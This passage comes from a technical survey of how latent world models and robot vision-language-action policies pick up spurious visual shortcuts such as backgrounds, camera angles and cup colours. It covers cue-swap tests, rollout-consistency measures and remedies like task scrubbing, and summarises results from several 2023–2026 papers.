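Reacher failed the check. The distance between the copy and the original was 223, larger than the 193 produced by turning the arm 23 degrees. The renderer had drawn the chequered floor slightly out of place in the copy. When Bhosikar and colleagues used such a copy as the goal picture, with the arm exactly where it should be, LeWM's success rate fell from 56.0 to 27.3 percent over 150 runs.

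This was an unplanned background test, and LeWM did badly on it. The floor pattern has no bearing on where the arm should go, yet a small shift in it had more effect than a large movement of the arm. If the floor never moved in the training images, the shifted pattern was an unfamiliar input, so the result isn't evidence of a shortcut. Without the check, an experimenter who moved the arm and re-rendered the scene would have blamed the arm for a failure that the floor caused.

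### Why linear erasure leaves the pose readable

An experimenter could also try to delete the block's pose from the latent state instead of editing the image. Wang and Lu used one such method, linear erasure, on classifiers to make linear probes fail. It may not be enough in LeWM, where the direction in which the latent state shifts when the block moves depends on where the block is. Bhosikar and colleagues compared the direction of the shift for a tiny movement with that for a larger movement from the same starting point. The cosine between the two directions was at least 0.90 when the larger movement was 2 to 4 pixels, but 0.28 when it was 32 pixels. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

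Linear erasure can leave nonlinear information about a variable in the latent state. Suppose x is the block's position, spread evenly on both sides of zero, and the latent state is (x, x²). Linear erasure deletes only the first number, because x² has no linear correlation with x, but x² still gives the block's distance from the centre. In LeWM, Bhosikar and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe could still recover the block's pose after the best possible linear erasure. As with the classifiers, a linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

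### Does latent distance rank plans correctly?

A planner compares the predicted outcomes of candidate plans from one starting point, rather than random scenes. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested that comparison directly in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. For each of 30 start-goal pairs, they drew 64 random action sequences and ranked them by predicted latent distance to the goal. They then executed every sequence in the simulator, ranked the real outcomes, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists.

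Wang and colleagues trained several versions of LeWM on Push-T for one pass through the data. One adds inverse dynamics. Another, DA-LeWM, also learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the current and goal latents. The extra networks shape the latent state during training but aren't used in planning. In the table, the final candidates are the 30 elites left after the last round of the planner's search. Wang and colleagues measured these on 15 pairs.

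| Model | Probe score for physical state (R²) | Rank correlation, random plans | Rank correlation, final candidates | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 49.3% |
| With inverse dynamics | 0.89 | 0.42 | −0.09 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 92.7% |

The probe scores are nearly identical while success differs by 43 points, so a probe would not have helped choose among these models. The rank correlation separates LeWM from the other two, but it doesn't account for why DA-LeWM succeeds so much more often than the version with inverse dynamics alone. Each version comes from a single training run, and the large gap was measured early in training. After ten passes, DA-LeWM reached 98.7 percent, compared with a published 96 percent for LeWM.

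Part of the unexplained gap may come from how Wang and colleagues score the real outcomes, which is by summing squared differences in position, velocity and angle without weighting them. The success rule allows a position error of 20 units and an angle error of 20 degrees, which is only 0.35 radians. A plan that fails because it leaves the block badly turned can therefore score almost as well as one that turns it correctly.

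Among the final candidates, the correlation is close to zero for every version. *D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty, where the plan that ends closest to the goal in latent space does worse than an available alternative, and trains its model on executed outcomes to correct this. The near-zero correlation need not be serious, because the planner has already discarded most bad plans and the remaining ones resemble each other. DA-LeWM still succeeded in 92.7 percent of runs.

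The method fails when random plans rarely touch the object. On Cube, as many as 63 of the 64 plans left the cube in exactly the same place, so there was almost no difference in outcome to rank them by.

Where it works, the method would be a good test for shortcuts. Changing the background doesn't change the physics, so the experimenter needs to execute the 64 plans only once. They can then swap the background in the start and goal images, rank the plans again by latent distance, and check whether the new ranking agrees less with the real outcomes.

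### Latent rollout consistency

Probes and swaps examine the encoder, so they can miss a faulty predictor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrate this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* using CartPole, where a controller swings a pole upright by moving a cart. They planned with the true simulator and added noise to its forecasts. The reward fell as the noise grew, but probes still recovered every variable perfectly.

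Their measure, latent rollout consistency (LRC), tests the predictor over many steps. The model encodes the start of a recording and then forecasts H steps ahead using the recorded actions, without seeing any more images. Call the result ẑ, and call the encoding of what really happened z. Then

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

where the sums run over the test recordings and z̄ is the average of z. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and always predicting the average scores zero. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used 1,000 recordings of random actions for each environment. They also trained probes, because a latent state that holds very little can be easy to forecast.

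A high score over a short horizon can mean less than it seems. Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, calculated what a model would score by copying its last latent state forward. On Push-T, one step ahead, copying scores 0.81 by the same kind of measure and LeWM scores 0.99. They recommend reporting how much of the remaining gap a model closes:

lift = (score − copying score) / (1 − copying score)

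For LeWM the lift is 0.96, so it has learned to do far more than copy. For DINO-WM, the copying score on Push-T is 0.35, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on how the latent numbers are grouped. With the grouping that gives 0.95, even an untrained predictor scores 0.54. Backgrounds that stay still within each recording make this worse, because copying reproduces them exactly.

### High reward with inaccurate dynamics

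Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three tasks, once from the true physical state and once from images. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so in some CartPole runs they also supplied the true velocities.

| Model on CartPole | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
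| TD-MPC2, one image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earns almost the same reward in both of its rows, although its 30-step forecasts are accurate in one and nearly useless in the other. With its usual input of three images and no velocities, it scored only 29.6 percent even at ten steps. DreamerV3 also earned high rewards from images despite poor 30-step forecasts. The pattern held when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested each model on recordings made by its own controller, so random actions do not explain it.

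LeWM has the opposite problem. Its forecasts from images and velocities stay accurate for 30 steps, but it gets little reward. Those steps cover less than a second, but swinging the pole up takes longer.

LeWM with the true state makes nearly perfect forecasts and earns a good reward, so the claim in the paper's abstract that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment is slightly too strong. The claim fits the results better for models that learn from images.

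### Removing TD-MPC2's learned heads

TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor forecasts because it has other learned parts to rely on. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its reward, value and policy networks, known as heads, and planned with the frozen encoder and predictor alone. A small probe, g, translated each predicted latent state into physical quantities, and the planner minimised their weighted distance from a goal state s*:

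C = Σₕ Σ_d w_d (g(ẑₕ)_d − s*_d)²

Here h counts the steps of the plan, d runs over the physical quantities, and w_d is the weight of quantity d. Models trained on the true state recovered their usual reward of about 900 on CartPole and on Pendulum, a similar task without the cart. Models trained on images reached only about 400 on CartPole and 550 on Pendulum. On Reacher, looking one step ahead was enough, and both kinds of model earned about 950.

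Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that the learned heads compensate for inaccurate dynamics. The experiment supports this, but it required longer forecasts than TD-MPC2 ever uses in normal operation. TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead and uses its value network to estimate returns beyond that. Without that network, the planner had to look 20 to 50 steps ahead. The model's poor long-range dynamics would be a handicap for anyone reusing it for a new goal, but much less of one on the task it was trained on.

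A test of the predictor would also miss a value network that has learned to use an irrelevant lamp in its estimates. The reward and value heads need a separate cue swap, in which the experimenter changes the lamp and compares the predicted rewards and values.

### Thirty tasks, and what they leave open

To look beyond three tasks, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider analysed a released TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 control tasks at once. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and 30-step LRC was −0.11. With only 30 points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.26, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The individual cases are more convincing than the correlation, because on most of the tasks with a walking figure, the model earned close to the maximum reward with an LRC near zero. Poor vision can't explain the low LRC, since the model received the true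 physical state instead of images.

These are all simulated control tasks, and in the three main ones the controller moves a pendulum, a cart or an arm and never has to push an object. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose them because they are simple, and present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that a successful controller must contain an accurate model. The size of the gap in robot manipulation is unknown.

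They also suggest that training on rewards may allow "task-specific shortcuts", but they did not vary any cue, so low consistency in their experiments is not evidence of a spurious feature. Testing this suggestion would require planting a correlation, as Resani and Shi did, running the same rollouts with the correlation intact and reversed, and decoding the block's predicted position at each step. If the predictor relies on the cue, it should misplace the block when the correlation is reversed, in the direction the original correlation implies, and the error should grow as the rollout gets longer.

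## Shortcut tests on robot policies and physical robots

Researchers have already planted correlations of this kind in the training data of robot policies, sometimes in experiments on physical robots. A policy maps the current image, and often an instruction, directly to an action. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which build on a network pretrained on images and text. Tests designed for classifiers are easier to apply to policies than to world models because the task a robot attempts works much like a label. If the instruction names the left cup and the robot reaches for the right one, an observer can record the mistake without decoding a latent state.

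### Early tests in simulation

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, built eight simulated tasks with a correlation that was present in training but not in testing. Four were driving tasks, and four used Robosuite, a simulator of robot arms. In the Door task, the handle's position was correlated with the door's. The policies received short lists of physical variables instead of images, so errors in image recognition couldn't cause their failures.

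The table gives rewards on the Robosuite tasks for SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and for RSC-SAC, the method Ding and colleagues propose. Rewards are scaled so that 1 equals SAC's reward under training conditions.

| Task | SAC, correlation intact | SAC, correlation broken | RSC-SAC, correlation broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Stack | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
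| Wipe | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Door | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC breaks the correlation by swapping single variables between recorded states, and uses a learned model to predict what would happen next. Adding random noise to the states, a common way to make policies robust, did not help on Door, where the two noise-based methods scored 0.07 and 0.10. Small noise leaves a correlation largely intact. A method based on bisimulation, the principle behind the encoder of Toso and colleagues, scored 0.01 on Door both before and after the change. Its relative loss is zero only because it never learned the task.

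### How pooled data sets create shortcuts

Spurious correlations can appear in training data without anyone planting them. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many projects. They told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three tried to pick up a coke can instead. The spoon task and the can task came from different data sets in the collection, so the policies had probably learned to choose the task by how the scene looked.

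Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the pooled data sets. The images within each varied far less than those in ordinary image collections, and the data sets hardly overlapped. Of 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one data set.

They also derived how this structure links a task, u, to an irrelevant cue, v, such as the camera angle. Suppose two equally large data sets share no tasks and no camera angles, and that task and angle are independent within each. The angle then reveals which data set an image came from, and so narrows down the task. This is worth exactly one bit of mutual information, I. Dividing by the average entropy of u and v gives

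2I / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (D + 4)

where D is the sum of the entropies of task and angle within the two data sets, in bits. With one task and one angle in each data set, D is 0 and the measure is 1, so the angle determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, D is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. But the one bit of information is still there, and the angle still rules out half the tasks. Variety within each data set therefore makes the shortcut less complete without removing it.

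A second result is an upper bound on the measure. The bound falls to zero when the data sets contain all the same tasks and camera angles, but the proof works only if each task and angle is also equally common in both data sets. Suppose 90 percent of one data set shows task A and 90 percent is filmed from the left, independently, while in the other data set each of these shares is 10 percent. Both data sets contain the same tasks and angles, yet guessing task A from the left view and task B from the right would be correct 82 percent of the time. Waterbirds has the same problem, since each kind of bird appears on both backgrounds but in very unequal numbers.

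Controlled experiments in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, mostly agreed with the theory. Xing and colleagues trained policies on two data sets with different tasks and camera angles, then tested them with the angles swapped. Widening the range of angles within each data set, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three policies. But extra variety did harm when it was tied to the task. When each task had its own angle, which raised the number of angles from two to ten, one policy's success on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero.

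They then fine-tuned π₀, a large pretrained VLA, on a physical robot. One camera recorded 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, and a second camera recorded 20 of moving a snack bag. Both bags were always on the table. For the test, they swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per condition. People watched the videos and gave each trial a shortcut score of 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

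| Fine-tuning data | Mean shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.60 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object seen by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same, plus generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though each bag still appeared with only one camera. Learning that the camera was irrelevant for one object seems to have carried over to the other two. However, adding the third object also meant more demonstrations, and the experiment had no control with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original pairs. With so few trials, the difference between the two remedies could be due to chance.

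### Background colour and the bookshelf

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) planted a correlation between background colour and movement. A robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The training data had equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls appeared more often in front of a white background. In the tests, the background was always white, and the number and position of the other books varied slightly.

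The policy succeeded in 44 percent of 25 trials. It often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell. Agia and colleagues traced these failures to particular demonstrations with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more. For each demonstration, they calculated

influence = average over test runs of R × (effect of the demonstration on the probability of the run's actions)

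where R is 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a negative score. The lowest scores went mainly to horizontal pulls in front of white. After Agia and colleagues filtered out half the demonstrations by this score and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84 percent of trials. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents such tracing as a way to diagnose failures in deployed robots.

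A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to tell successful test runs from failed ones. It attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present in the failed runs. The white background was present in every run, so it could not help the classifier distinguish failures from successes.

The constant background also limits what can be concluded from the 44 percent. The wrong pulls followed the planted correlation, and changing the data corrected many of them, which is good evidence of a shortcut. However, removing horizontal pulls from the training data could make a policy pull vertically more often whatever the background. Repeating the same book arrangements with the other background colour would separate the two explanations.

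In another task, Agia and colleagues changed the weight distribution inside a recycling bin without changing its appearance. The original policy always tried to slide the bin and failed every time. This is a useful test of robustness but not of shortcuts, because the new weight distribution also changed the right action.

### Does predicting the future remove a shortcut?

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether learning by prediction discourages shortcuts in a VLA policy. The question matters for world models because they also learn by prediction. The paper's method, DILL, first trains two encoders on short video clips. The task encoder learns to produce similar latents for the same clip under two different appearances, such as two camera angles. The domain encoder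 learns to produce similar latents for different clips that share an appearance. A regulariser penalises overlap in the information the two encoders store.

The policy then learns to predict the task encoder's latent for the next few frames, and chooses its actions using that prediction and a representation of the current image. A second regulariser separates this representation from the domain latent. DILL is not a world model in the sense used here, because its prediction does not take a candidate action as input and so cannot be used to compare plans.

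Kim and colleagues used Xing and colleagues' LIBERO test, in which the policy trained on five tasks seen only from the left and five seen only from the right. The swapped tests showed each task from the other side, using angles from the edges of the training ranges, so only the pairing of task and angle was new. Kim's team also tested an unfamiliar angle midway between the two ranges. The last column shows how often the policy carried out a task associated with the view instead of the commanded one. All figures are percentages.

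| Policy | Success, training pairs | Success, unfamiliar middle view | Success, swapped views | Followed the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VLA | 68 | 22 | 0 | 73 |
| Plain VLA with augmented data | 82 | 10 | 2 | 69 |
| Predicts ordinary future latents | 76 | 24 | 0 | 65 |
| DILL without the separated current representation | 60 | 44 | 44 | 6 |
| DILL without future prediction | 50 | 62 | 62 | 3 |
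| Full DILL | 66 | 62 | 58 | 5 |

The plain VLA did better from an angle it had never seen than from familiar angles paired with the wrong tasks. This is expected if it relied on a shortcut, whereas if unfamiliarity were the problem, it should have done worse from the new angle. Predicting ordinary future latents barely helped, and the version of DILL without prediction avoided the shortcut as well as the full version did. Separating task from appearance therefore seems to have removed the shortcut, while prediction mainly recovered success on the training pairs.

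A second test used LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, background or sensor noise without planting a correlation. Full DILL succeeded in 69.1 percent of these runs, compared with 38.2 percent for the plain VLA with the same augmented data. On unchanged scenes they succeeded in 81.6 and 82.0 percent of runs, so measuring the drop in absolute or relative terms doesn't affect the comparison. Sensor noise accounts for half of the gap, with success rates of 68.7 and 6.3 percent. Without that category, the average gap is 20 points instead of 31.

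The improvement did not extend to the LIBERO-Plus tests with changed instructions, where DILL succeeded in 2.9 percent of runs and OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, succeeded in 70.5 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute DILL's low score to weak generalisation across instructions, which DILL was not designed to improve.

A physical-robot experiment paired red targets with a left camera and blue targets with a right camera, then swapped the cameras. DILL followed the command in 80.2 percent of trials and never took the shortcut of choosing the target associated with the camera view. The plain VLA followed the command in 29.7 percent of trials and took the shortcut in 47.2 percent. A variant of DILL that learned from the current task latent instead of a future one followed the command in 83.3 percent and also never took the shortcut, so avoiding it did not require prediction here either.

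### Scrubbing visual cues during training

The measures used so far separate failure from shortcut use, and Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) show in *When Listening Becomes Easier* why both need measuring. They trained several VLAs on two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera angle, then tested each task from the other's angle. Their shortcut rate is the percentage of these swapped runs in which the robot attempts the task that had that camera angle in training. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

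| Policy | Success before scrubbing | Shortcut rate before | Success after scrubbing | Shortcut rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| π₀ | 0 | 99 | 48 | 0 |
| π₀.₅ | 0 | 100 | 28 | 28 |

Before scrubbing, SmolVLA and π₀ both failed in at least 90 percent of crossed runs, but π₀ nearly always attempted the wrong task and SmolVLA never did. Their success rates don't show this difference. Both models were trained on the same data, so the shortcut also depends on the model. Changing only SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language network produced shortcuts.

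Task scrubbing, the remedy that Gerigk and colleagues propose, adds a classifier that tries to identify the task from the policy's visual features. Training improves the classifier but reverses its gradient before passing it to the visual network, which therefore learns to make the task harder to identify. The total loss is

action loss + w × classification loss

where w sets the strength of the scrubbing. The visual features keep shifting during training, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide to the task.

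Linear probes trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the visual features. In DILL, the accuracy of linear probes for viewpoint, lighting and noise fell from 64.4 percent in the plain VLA to 25.4 percent, where chance is 21.7 percent. Both methods greatly reduced shortcuts, so a policy can stop relying on a cue that a probe can still find.

The method is not yet reliable. One of the three π₀.₅ runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90 percent. Gerigk and colleagues also chose w partly based on success on the crossed pairs, so the test data influenced the training. In ordinary use, the crossed results would not be available for choosing w.

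In a repeat of the experiment on a physical robot, the robot had to place a cup on the left or right according to an instruction. In training, purple cups went left and green cups went right. In a stronger version, the purple-cup demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background. Each crossed success rate below comes from 40 trials with one trained model.

| Cue and policy | Success before scrubbing | Shortcut rate before | Success after scrubbing | Shortcut rate after |
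|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup colour, SmolVLA | 77.5% | 0% | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| Cup colour, SmolVLA-V1 | 57.5% | 17.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Colour and towel, SmolVLA | 47.5% | 27.5% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Colour and towel, SmolVLA-V1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Adding the towel made the shortcut much stronger, but the towel was always paired with a cup colour, so the experiment can't establish whether the towel alone would have been enough. Testing that would require a condition with the towel and a single cup colour. Because some simulated training runs failed, one successful model per condition doesn't establish how often scrubbing works on hardware.

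Gerigk and colleagues also found a way to estimate shortcut use without moving the robot. They feed the policy the first image of a crossed pair and record its internal state, h. They then compare h with the average states for the two training pairs, one of which shares the instruction (c_task) and the other the cue (c_cue):

action margin = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

A positive margin means the state is closer to the one that goes with the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, ranking the models by margin gave a similar order to ranking them by shortcut rate (Kendall's rank correlation was 0.83).

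### A world model in an unfamiliar laboratory

World models are harder to test on hardware. Nobody can restore a real scene exactly, which rules out paired rollouts. People also have to reset the objects between trials, which keeps the number of trials low. Moving a robot system to a new place usually changes several things at once.

*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation with all of these limits. The method uses a latent world model to choose among candidate actions. The policy, π₀, generates five short action sequences, and a fixed list adds eight simple movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper. The world model predicts the result of all 13 in the latent space of a frozen DINOv2 encoder. A decoder turns the predictions into images, and a separate value model scores how far each one advances the instruction. The robot carries out the sequence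 with the highest score.

Cui and colleagues tested the system in a different laboratory without retraining any part of it. The robot, its low-level controller, the cameras, the background, the lighting and the objects all changed at once. The robot had to pick up an unfamiliar object and place it in a container, with 20 trials for each of four objects.

| How the robot chose its actions | Successes in 80 trials |
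|---|---|
| One π₀ proposal, no world model | 19 |
| Best-scored π₀ proposal | 34 |
| Best-scored simple movement | 0 |
| Random choice from all 13 candidates | 0 |
| Best-scored of all 13 candidates | 53 |

The full system raised success from 23.75 to 66.25 percent, far more than sampling error could explain. The random-choice control is weak because eight of its 13 candidates were simple movements that can't complete the task alone. The second row is better evidence for the ranking, because ranking only π₀'s proposals still nearly doubled the number of successes. So the forecasts and the value model together remained useful after all six changes.

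This result shows more about overall robustness than a simulated background change can, because the system worked with real cameras, real contact and a combination of changes that nobody had tuned it for. The world model improved on π₀ in the new setting, but Cui and colleagues did not run the same tests in the original laboratory, so the result doesn't show whether, or by how much, the move reduced its success rate.

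The test provides even less evidence about any single cue. If the robot fails to grasp a phone, the cause could be the phone's appearance, the lighting, the camera position, the controller or something else outside the world model. Cui and colleagues saw some failures in which none of the candidate actions made progress, and others in which the value model scored a worse action higher because the outcomes looked alike from the only camera view.

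Success does not rule out a shortcut either. A background that shifts all 13 forecasts in the same way may leave their ranking unchanged, as in the tray example. The new laboratory also did not reverse any known training correlation, so a shortcut could have gone unnoticed if its cue was absent or still matched the right action.

An experimenter can still test a single cue on hardware if the robot doesn't move. They can photograph a block, change the cloth behind it without touching the block, and photograph it again. Running the planner on both images with the same random numbers shows whether the cloth changes the first planned action. Like the action margin, this test needs no physical rollout, so the experimenter can repeat it across hundreds of scenes, but it doesn't show whether either action would succeed.

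Measuring success rates requires real trials, but a balanced design gives more precise estimates from the same number of trials. Suppose an experimenter wants to separate the effects of background, lighting, camera and object, each with two settings. Running all 16 combinations eight times takes 128 trials and gives every factor 64 trials at each setting. If the success rate is near 50 percent, the margin of error on each factor's average effect is about 17 percentage points. The margin would be about 27 points if the same 128 trials were split evenly between an unchanged condition and four conditions that each change one factor.

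Both procedures can identify a shortcut only if the cue was correlated with the outcome in training. An experimenter could create such a correlation for a world model by recreating the tray example with real blocks and cloths, then test for the shortcut by swapping the cloths and comparing the first pushes.
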